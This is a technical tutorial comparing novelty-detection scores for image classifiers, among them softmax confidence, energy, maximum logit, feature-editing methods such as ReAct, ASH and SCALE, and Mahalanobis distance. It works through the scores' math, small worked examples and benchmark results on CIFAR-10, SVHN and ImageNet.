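# Choosing a score for novelty detection: energy, Mahalanobis distance and likelihood compared

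## What a novelty score has to do

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a machine-learning model has learned. The class a classifier assigns is not enough to detect novelty, because a network with ten output classes assigns one of those ten to every input. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute this problem to the closed-set assumption, common in machine learning, that inputs met in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. The usual remedy is to give each input a numerical novelty score. Authors differ on whether a higher score means a more familiar or a more novel input. If it means more familiar, the system declines to classify any input that scores below a cut-off.

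For example, one standard test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The classifier is then given photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a collection of digits from street-level pictures. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows one such photograph that the classifier assigned to a single animal or vehicle class with a probability of 0.99.

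### From photograph to score

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Successive layers transform them, and the last layer before the output holds the features, a vector $h(x)$ of perhaps a few hundred activations. From the features the network computes one raw output, or logit, for each class $k$, using weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ that it learned in training:

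$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Softmax then converts the ten logits into ten probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The ten softmax probabilities sum to one by construction, with no eleventh for "none of the above", and they depend only on the gaps between logits. If the truck logit is 7 and the other nine are 0, softmax gives truck a probability of 0.99. It gives the same 0.99 if the truck logit is 1 and the others are −6. So an image of a house number can get a high truck probability without looking like a truck, as long as its truck logit is well above the others.

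Novelty scores are computed at different points along this path. The simplest logit-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. The energy score is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, and it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, which uses one pair of images chosen to show the difference, MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The Mahalanobis score uses the features, one layer earlier, and measures how far $h(x)$ lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. All of these scores are post-hoc, meaning they need a trained classifier but no retraining. A likelihood score needs no classifier, since it comes from a separate density model fitted to the training data.

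Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that each family of methods measures something close to novelty but distinct from it.

| Family | Source of the number | Question it answers | How a house number gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-based (MSP, energy) | Logits or softmax probabilities | How strongly do the outputs favour a known class? | One logit happens to be large |
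| Feature-based (Mahalanobis) | Features | How far is this from the training features? | Its features land near those of trucks |
| Likelihood | Separate density model | How high is the fitted density here? | The density model rates digits highly |

### Near and far

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Taken literally, this definition makes many kinds of input OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images did not obviously stop being ID at any step. Researchers who study novelty scores mostly avoid this difficulty by taking OOD inputs from classes that the classifier lacks, so a picture of a house number counts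 as OOD but an overexposed photo of a dog does not.

Some novel inputs are closer to the training data than others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects such as bottles and apples, and on far-OOD images of house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. It leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR, since a cat, for example, is not novel to a CIFAR-10 classifier. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for the benchmark to sort other data sets by content, so it grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore struggle with near-OOD images almost by definition on ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR-10 this is a finding.

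### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Given a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the system accepts an input when $s(x) \ge \tau$. Choosing $\tau$ requires held-out ID images but no OOD data. The threshold is set so that 95% of those images score at or above it, which means the system rejects one ID image in twenty. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system still accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

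AUROC does without a threshold. It is the chance that a random ID input $x$ scores above a random OOD input $z$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x) > s(z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x) = s(z)\big)$$

Suppose four CIFAR-10 photographs score 11, 9, 8 and 5, and two house numbers score 7 and 4. The photograph correctly scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of a photograph and a house number, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have equal AUROC for every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have equal FPR95. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so taking logs or rescaling changes neither.

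The two measures can rank scores differently, as they did on the house numbers. With Liu and colleagues' 2020 network, replacing MSP with energy cut the share of house numbers accepted from 48.49% to 35.59%, but also lowered AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. Acceptance rates remain high with newer networks. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was above 60%.

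FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Liu and colleagues both treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of familiar images refused at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The two numbers are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

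### Novel is not the same as wrong

When the network labels a blurred cat "dog", the failure is of a different kind, because the input is familiar but the label is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) describes both problems and offers MSP as a baseline for both, which may be one reason people still confuse them.

A classifier with no class for digits cannot label a house number correctly, so every novel input it accepts is an error. Classifiers also make many errors on inputs that are not novel, and even a perfect novelty detector would miss those. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector using the true ID and OOD labels. Across 18 tests with novel classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. This share falls as novel inputs become rarer, because more of the errors are then ordinary mistakes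 on familiar inputs.

Catching errors and detecting novelty call for different ideal scores, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains. The ideal score for catching errors is the expected loss of the prediction, which for plain accuracy is the probability that the predicted label is wrong. The ideal novelty score depends only on how common similar inputs are in each source, not on labels. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when the two tasks are confused. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several defensible labels. These images are familiar but make the outputs uncertain, and logit-based scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

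One response is to use one score to judge whether an input is familiar and another to judge whether its predicted label is right, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that using a specialised novelty score alongside MSP helped clearly against far-OOD data but only marginally against near-OOD data. Consistent with this, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) judged scores by the classifier errors they caught across many kinds of shift, and found that a plain softmax baseline did best overall.

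### Why a density is not a probability

Likelihood scores and the theory of what an ideal score would be both use probability densities, because the probability of any one exact image is practically zero. The density at an image is the probability of a small neighbourhood around it divided by the neighbourhood's volume. It can exceed 1, and it depends on the scale used to record the data.

Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Bright values are then denser: 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, against 0.6 at $x = 0.3$. Store $x^2$ in place of $x$ and the density becomes 1 everywhere. Store $x^3$ and the order flips, with 0.74 for the bright pixel and 2.22 for the dim one. These are the same pixels and no information has gone missing. The rule behind the numbers is that a reversible recoding $f$ divides the density by the factor by which it stretches the scale at that point:

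$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, extend this to any number of dimensions and show that a suitable recoding can give each point any chosen density. Whether an image has a low density therefore depends on its encoding as well as on the image itself. The argument assumes a perfect density model, so better training would not solve the problem.

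A ratio of two densities doesn't have this defect. Recoding divides both by the same factor, which cancels.

### The best possible score

The ratio is also the right thing to want. Write

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}$$

for the density of an input among familiar data over its density among unfamiliar data. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma about statistical tests which Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, apply to novelty: among all detectors that refuse a given share of ID inputs, the one that refuses those with the lowest $r$ catches the most OOD inputs.

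The reasoning is that of spending a budget. Suppose the system may refuse 5% of familiar images. Refusing a small region of image space costs the familiar probability in that region and gains the unfamiliar probability in it. The best plan is to begin where the gain per unit of cost is greatest, which is where $r$ is lowest, and to carry on until the 5% is used up. Since the same order is right for every budget, $r$ attains the lowest possible FPR95 and the highest possible AUROC. (Lowest possible need not be low. Where the two distributions overlap, some errors remain whatever one does.)

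If a fraction $\pi$ of arriving inputs is familiar, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular one is:

$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, r(x)}{\pi\, r(x) + 1 - \pi}$$

This increases with $r$ for any $\pi$, so the frequency of novelties affects where to set the threshold but not the ranking.

### Every score is a guess about the unfamiliar

The catch is $p_{\text{OOD}}$. Nobody who puts a classifier into use knows the density of everything it might meet, so a score has to stand in for the ratio without it, and in doing so it amounts to a guess. Zhang and Wischik work backwards from score to guess. For the entropy $H(x)$ of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes, the implied density is

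$$p_{\text{OOD}}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\, p_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

The implied density describes more animals and vehicles, with the ambiguous ones over-represented. This matches cats that resemble dogs reasonably well, but matches house numbers poorly. Almost any score has an implied density of this sort, so writing one down doesn't by itself refute the score. It shows what one would have to believe for the score to be ideal.

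A likelihood score reflects the belief that novelties are spread uniformly over all possible inputs, because ranking by $p_{\text{ID}}$ alone is the same as ranking by $r$ when $p_{\text{OOD}}$ is constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the equivalent statement that ID density gives the same ranking as an ideal classifier trained to tell ID images from uniform noise. They doubt that telling photographs from noise reveals much about photographs of other things, and their doubt seems reasonable. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ID density can be the optimal score only if inputs with equal ID density also have equal OOD density. A uniform OOD density is the simplest case that meets this condition.

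Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates, and one that is uniform over pixel values is not uniform over features. *FLatS* (2023) points out that most distance-based scores also assume uniformity, but in feature space. Whether that is a better guess depends on what the network learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

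*FLatS* gives a one-dimensional example in which the uniform guess fails badly. Familiar values follow a standard normal distribution, and unfamiliar values follow a normal distribution with the same centre and a tenth of the spread. The value 0 has the highest ID density, but its OOD density is ten times higher. Ranking by ID density here gives an AUROC of about 6%, far worse than guessing. If the unfamiliar values are instead ten times as spread out as the familiar ones, the same score reaches 94%. Reversing the score swaps the two figures. A compromise that accepts only values with absolute values between 0.3 and 3 gets about 88% against the narrow novelty and 77% against the wide one, both well above chance but below 94%.

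Real networks behave the same way. Li, Lu and colleagues chose the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of new classes. With those directions, the Mahalanobis score worked better on that set but worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods and also found that none was best on every data set.

Anyone fitting a score to a classifier therefore has to guess how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones. The guess depends mostly on whether the score comes from the logits, the features or a separate density model, and a correction, such as dividing by a second density, changes it. Testing the guess requires unfamiliar data like those the system will meet in use, since a score that detects images of house numbers may miss images of bottles. The threshold can be set from familiar data alone, but it then controls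 only how many familiar inputs the system rejects, and the number of unfamiliar inputs it accepts remains unknown.

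## Scoring from the logits: softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy

The logits are the cheapest source of a novelty score, because the classifier computes them for every input anyway. For the maximum softmax probability (MSP), one keeps only the top softmax probability:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

MSP can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so MSP still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%. Only the order of the scores matters for this task, so MSP can be useful even if its values are unreliable as probabilities.

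Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping softmax and using the largest logit as the score, $M(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$. They designed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them hard to tell apart, where a photograph of a familiar object can get a low MSP because several similar classes share the probability. On CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap little, switching from MSP to maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs. On photographs of scenes from new classes, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

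The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

(Their paper defines energy with the opposite sign, as in physics, so familiar inputs have low energy there.) The largest logit dominates the sum, which makes $S(x)$ a smoothed version of $M(x)$. With $K$ classes, $S(x)$ lies between $M(x)$ and $M(x) + \log K$.

Here are the three scores for four made-up inputs to a ten-class classifier:

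| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 7, the other nine 0 | 0.99 | 7 | 7.01 |
| Truck 1, the other nine −6 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Cat 7, dog 7, the other eight 0 | 0.50 | 7 | 7.70 |
| All ten 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 7.30 |

MSP is the same for both trucks, although each logit differs by 6 between them. For the animal that could be a cat or a dog, MSP is half as high as for the trucks, but the energy score is the highest in the table. In the last row, the network gives all ten classes the same probability, so MSP is at its minimum, yet the energy score is higher than for the clear truck in the first row.

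### What softmax removes

Taking the log of MSP shows how the three scores are related:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \log \frac{e^{M(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = M(x) - S(x)$$

Log MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms include the overall level of the logits, so it cancels. Liu and colleagues object that both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels a signal that each carries.

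"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number. Their maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) are 1.0 and 0.99, and their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log of the MSP, and the log of 0.99 is only −0.01, so the largest logits were about 11.2 and 7.1. Nearly all of the difference in energy therefore came from the largest logit, and the maximum logit would have separated these two images just as well.

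The identity can also be turned round:

$$S(x) = M(x) - \log \text{MSP}(x)$$

The last term is zero when the classifier is certain and grows as its probabilities spread out, up to 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. Because the energy score adds this term to the maximum logit, it raises the scores of images the classifier is unsure about. This improves detection if those images are mostly familiar, such as ImageNet photographs with several defensible labels, but worsens it if they are mostly novel.

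### What training does to the energy score

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability they give to the correct label $y$. For one image this loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = S(x) - f_y(x)$$

Liu and colleagues argue that minimising the cross-entropy loss raises the energy score $S(x)$ for training images, even though the loss seems to favour a lower score. A training step raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p(y \mid x)$ and lowers every other logit $j$ in proportion to $p(j \mid x)$. The score depends on all of these logits, but they argue that the correct one dominates the sum for training images, so its increase outweighs the decreases in the others.

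Training raises an image's energy score $S(x)$ once the network mostly gets the image right. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.8 for truck and 0.2 for car, and the logits can move independently. A training step of unit size raises the truck logit by 0.2 and lowers the car logit by 0.2. To a first approximation, a change in one logit changes $S(x)$ by that amount times the probability of the class, so the energy score changes by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.12. If the probabilities are swapped, the truck logit rises by 0.8 and the car logit falls by 0.8, so the energy score changes by 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.48. In this example, the score falls while the probability of the correct label is below one half and rises once it is above.

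Cross-entropy does not determine the level of the logits, however. Adding a number $c(x)$, which can differ between inputs, to all of an input's logits changes the energy score by $c(x)$ but leaves the probabilities, the labels and the loss unchanged. Two networks with identical training loss can therefore have different energy scores, and neither network's scores have to follow the density of the data. The loss is also computed without any unfamiliar inputs. If energy separates them from familiar ones, that is a by-product of how trained networks tend to respond, and it needs checking on each network.

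A classifier can also be trained to widen the gap between the energy scores of familiar and novel images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on its original training images and a large collection of web images that stood in for novelties. An extra loss penalised familiar images with an energy score below 23 and stand-ins with a score above 5. In their tests, this worked much better than plain energy, but it is no longer a post-hoc score and it needs a collection of stand-ins.

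### Why the temperature stayed at 1

The energy score has an optional setting, the temperature $T$, by which one divides the logits:

$$S_T(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, $S_T(x)$ approaches the maximum logit. When $T$ is very large, it is close to $T \log K$ plus the average logit. Because $T \log K$ is the same for every input, the score then ranks inputs almost as the average logit does, and the average logit can be a very poor score. On two multi-label photograph datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues found that it had AUROCs of 47.9% and 55.5%, compared with more than 90% for the maximum logit.

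This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that the share of novel images accepted rose as they increased $T$ from 1 towards 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network. They kept $T = 1$, which also leaves nothing to tune.

For softmax, by contrast, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* found that a high temperature improves detection. At a large $T$, the ranking by MSP approaches the ranking by $M(x)$ minus the average logit. This spreads out values that crowd together just below 1 at $T = 1$.

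Multiplying every logit by 3 and keeping the temperature $T$ at 1 gives the same energy ranking as leaving the logits alone and setting $T$ to one third. A temperature of 1 is therefore not a neutral choice. It worked for Liu and colleagues' network, but that result depends on the size of the logits their training produced.

### When large logits mean a familiar input

Energy can improve on MSP only where the level of the logits is related to novelty, as it often is. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports average scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier of 9.09 on CIFAR-10 test images, 6.37 on the other objects in CIFAR-100 and 5.81 on house numbers. The scores for familiar images had a standard deviation of 1.51, so the groups overlap but their averages are clearly separated. An ImageNet classifier separated the groups less well.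 Its scores averaged 17.16 on familiar images, with a standard deviation of 4.38, and 14.02 on one near-OOD set.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) requires the known classes to be distinct enough that the classifier confidently assigns a familiar image to one of them.

**Far from the data.** Inputs that resemble nothing in the training set can also produce large logits. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. An input moved far enough in one direction enters a region that extends forever in that direction, so each logit keeps changing at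 a constant rate. If one logit rises faster than the rest, its lead grows without limit and MSP approaches 1.

If a classifier's two logits are $2x$ and $x$, MSP is 0.73 and the energy score is 2.31 at $x = 1$. At $x = 10$, MSP is above 0.999 and the energy score is 20. Both scores rise with $x$, so replacing MSP with the energy score does not help here. It does help in directions where all the logits fall, because the energy score then falls too, while MSP still goes to 1 if the logits fall at different rates.

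The theorem's relevance to photographs is less clear. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image is arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not guarantee that an image of a house number will get large logits. For bounded inputs like images, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that enforces low confidence far from the data. It resembles adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

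Some training methods make the size of the logits less informative. With label smoothing, for example, the target in a ten-class problem might be 0.91 for the correct class, instead of 1, and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. Smoothing therefore pulls all training images towards the same gap, so an especially typical truck no longer gets a larger one. A cosine classifier goes further by scaling the feature vector and the class weights to length one before multiplying them, so feature vectors that point in the same direction give identical logits whatever their length.

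### Logits without a common scale

Maximum logit and energy both compare logits across classes, so they are reliable only if a logit of 7 means much the same for one class as for another. That probably isn't true when a classifier learns its classes at different times.

Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, tested this situation. Their classifier learned the 200 bird species of a data set called CUB-200 in 5, 10 or 20 batches, without seeing earlier photographs again. Most of the network stayed frozen, and a linear output layer grew as new species arrived. The species learned so far counted as familiar and those in the next batch as novel, so every novelty was another bird. The AUROCs were as follows:

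| Score | 5 batches | 10 batches | 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.30% | 77.41% | 79.56% |
| Maximum logit | 84.16% | 80.91% | 78.08% |
| Energy | 83.75% | 79.90% | 73.42% |

Energy beats MSP by more than four points with 5 batches but trails it by six with 20. Comparisons along a row are slightly unreliable because the mix of familiar and novel species also changes with the number of batches, but the scores in each column come from the same networks and photographs. The pattern recurs on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Energy fell from 87.27% with 5 batches to 82.06% with 20, while MSP stayed near 85%.

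This is probably because species from different batches end up with logits of different sizes. Suppose the network learned one species early and now gives a photograph of it a logit of 5 for that species and 0 for the nine others. A novel bird that resembles two recently learned species gets 7 and 6.5 for those and 0 for the other eight. The energy scores are 5.06 for the familiar bird and 7.48 for the novel one, so the novel bird is wrongly ranked as more familiar. MSP ranks them correctly, with 0.94 and 0.62, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

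Udayangani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that, with a different kind of output layer, images of older classes were harder to tell from novel ones, which is consistent with it. The table also suggests that scale is not the full explanation. Energy and maximum logit differ only by the bonus for doubt, so that bonus must account for the 4.7-point gap between them at 20 batches.

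### Editing the features before computing the energy

A family of post-hoc methods keeps the energy formula but alters the features $h(x)$ before the output layer turns them into logits.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. For familiar photographs, the average activation was nearly the same for every feature, but for novel photographs a few features had averages high enough to produce a large logit by themselves. ReAct therefore caps each feature at a constant $c$, replacing $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$. With $c$ set at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, the share of novel nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection that were accepted fell from 55.72% to 20.38%.

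Setting the cap too low can make detection worse. At the 65th percentile, it cut off so much of the familiar features that the detector accepted an average of 74.62% of images across four novel data sets, compared with 58.41% without a cap. Sun and colleagues suspected that the spikes came from batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages recorded in training. The spikes vanished when they recomputed those averages on novel images. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similar spikes, so batch normalisation cannot be the only cause.

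ASH, introduced by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does nearly the reverse. It sets the smallest features of each input to zero, often 90% of them. One variant leaves the remaining features unchanged, another gives them all the same value, and a third, ASH-S, multiplies them by a factor that depends on how much the pruning removed. The best pruning percentage for ASH-S was 90 on ImageNet and 95 on CIFAR-10, while the equal-value variant did best on ImageNet at 65.

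It is strange that cutting the largest features and cutting the smallest should both help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that in ASH the multiplication does the good and the pruning does harm. Their own method, SCALE, drops the pruning and multiplies every feature by $e^{r}$, where

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{sum of all features}}{\text{sum of the features above the } p\text{th percentile}}$$

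The ratio is larger when activation is spread over many features than when it is concentrated in a few. For features of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the top two in the denominator, $r$ is 10/7 and the factor is 4.2. For 9, 1, 0 and 0, the total is the same, but $r$ is 1 and the factor is 2.7. SCALE therefore assumes that familiar inputs have more evenly spread features than novel ones. The predicted label rarely changes, because all features grow by the same factor. It can change only when the top classes are nearly tied and the class offsets determine which scores highest.

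Guglielmo and Masana propose a successor, RAS, that needs no percentile. They sort the features of each image in a familiar sample by size, then average the sorted lists position by position to get a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value and so on. For a new input, RAS replaces the largest feature's value with the typical largest value, the second largest with the typical second largest, and so on.

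The table shows what each method does to the features 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 3.5:

| Method | Setting in this example | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Cap at 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1 |
| ASH-S | Prune the lower half | 0, 2.8, 0, 10.9 |
| SCALE | Ratio uses the upper half | 0.6, 2.8, 1.2, 10.9 |
| RAS | Typical values 1.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 1.5 |

### Why a fix can break on another network

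Each of these edits depends on a particular difference between familiar and novel features, but that difference varies with the network and dataset. Guglielmo and Masana compared sorted features across networks and found that, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the strongest features were stronger for novel images than for familiar ones, as ReAct requires. With a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, they were weaker for novel images. Accordingly, ReAct raised the AUROC of energy from 84.03% to 87.15% on ImageNet but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 90.00% to 89.31%.

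SCALE has the same problem to a greater degree. Xu and colleagues' proof for it assumes that the features follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and that the mean is larger relative to the spread for familiar inputs than for novel ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that the second assumption failed in three of four standard combinations of network and data set. SCALE raised AUROC to 90.42% on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the best result of any method they tried there, but on CIFAR-10 it cut AUROC to 85.18%, nearly five points below plain energy.

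With many newer architectures, the problem starts earlier, when the scaling factor is calculated. ResNets apply ReLU just before the features, so no feature is negative and $r$ is at least 1. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, do not apply ReLU there, so their features can be negative. For example, features of 4, 2, −3 and −4 sum to −1 and the top two sum to 6, so $r$ is −1/6 and the factor is 0.85. The step is meant to amplify the features, but here it shrinks them, by an amount that depends mostly on how negative the rest are. On the larger of two ConvNeXt models, ASH-S had an AUROC of 26.86%, so it usually ranked novel images above familiar ones. Plain energy had an AUROC of only 59.36% on that network, which Guglielmo and Masana do not explain.

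RAS works with negative features because it uses only their order, and it reached 84.86% on the same ConvNeXt. SCALE beat it by almost four points on the ResNet-50, though SCALE's percentile was tuned on novel data. RAS gives every input the same set of feature values in a different order, so the feature norm no longer varies. On CIFAR-10 this narrowed the gap between the average familiar and novel energy scores from 3.1 to 2.0. But the scores within each group also became less scattered, and AUROC rose marginally, to 90.24%. Much of the variation in feature norm was apparently unrelated to novelty.

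*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the energy score using activations from one step before the features. In a convolutional network, each feature is usually the average of a small grid of activations, and averaging hides whether the grid had one sharp peak or a faint response all over. Catalyst takes the maximum or the standard deviation of each grid, caps it, adds up the results and multiplies the energy score by the total. It can be combined with ReAct, and the combination did best in the paper's tests on far-OOD images. It improved only marginally on SCALE in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

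## Scoring from the features: Mahalanobis distance and its corrections

A classifier's output layer discards much of the information in its features. With 512 features and ten classes, it reduces 512 numbers to ten logits, so an image can have very unusual features and still get ordinary logits. The Mahalanobis score avoids this loss by comparing an image's features directly with those of the training images.

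Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the score for trained neural networks. They run every training image through the classifier and average the features within each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. Then they subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix from the differences, pooled over all $N$ images:

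$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (h(x_i) - \mu_c)(h(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

This matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. All classes share it, because a separate matrix for each class would need far more data. The squared distance from a new input to class $c$ is

$$D_c(x) = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

and the score is $-\min_c D_c(x)$. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the score is twice the log density under the nearest class, plus a constant.

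Here is a small example with two features. Suppose the training set has four trucks with features (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5), and four cats in the same pattern around (10, 4). The truck mean is (0, 0), the cat mean is (10, 4), and the pooled variances are 9 and 0.25, with no correlation. Two new inputs arrive:

| New input | Squared Euclidean distance to truck, cat | Mahalanobis distance to truck, cat |
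|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16, 52 | 1.8, 68 |
| (0, 2) | 4, 104 | 16, 27.1 |

Both inputs are closest to the trucks by either measure. The second input is more familiar than the first by Euclidean distance but much less familiar by Mahalanobis distance. The training trucks have a standard deviation of 3 on the first feature and only 0.5 on the second, so a difference of 2 from the mean on the second feature is four standard deviations.

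### Why anyone expected Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities given the features have the form that a softmax layer computes. They inferred that a softmax classifier's features might be Gaussian within each class. The inference is weak, since many other feature distributions lead to the same probabilities.

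They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest $D_c(x)$ was about as accurate as the softmax classifier itself. This is weaker support than it seems. Multiplying out the distance gives

$$D_c(x) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

where $h$ is short for $h(x)$. The first term is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which class is nearest, but it does affect the novelty score. High accuracy therefore leaves untested a part of the distance on which novelty detection relies.

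### What the original method added

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5% of house-number images, compared with 67.5% for MSP. Lee and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6% with two additions.

One addition was to shift every pixel of an image by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the score, before scoring it. This was meant to separate familiar images from novel ones more clearly. The other was to use a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores from several layers of the network. Either addition alone cut the share of accepted house numbers to between 7% and 9%.

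Both need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same novel data set they then tested on. When they tuned on adversarially altered familiar images instead of real novelties, some results barely changed, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers accepted rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

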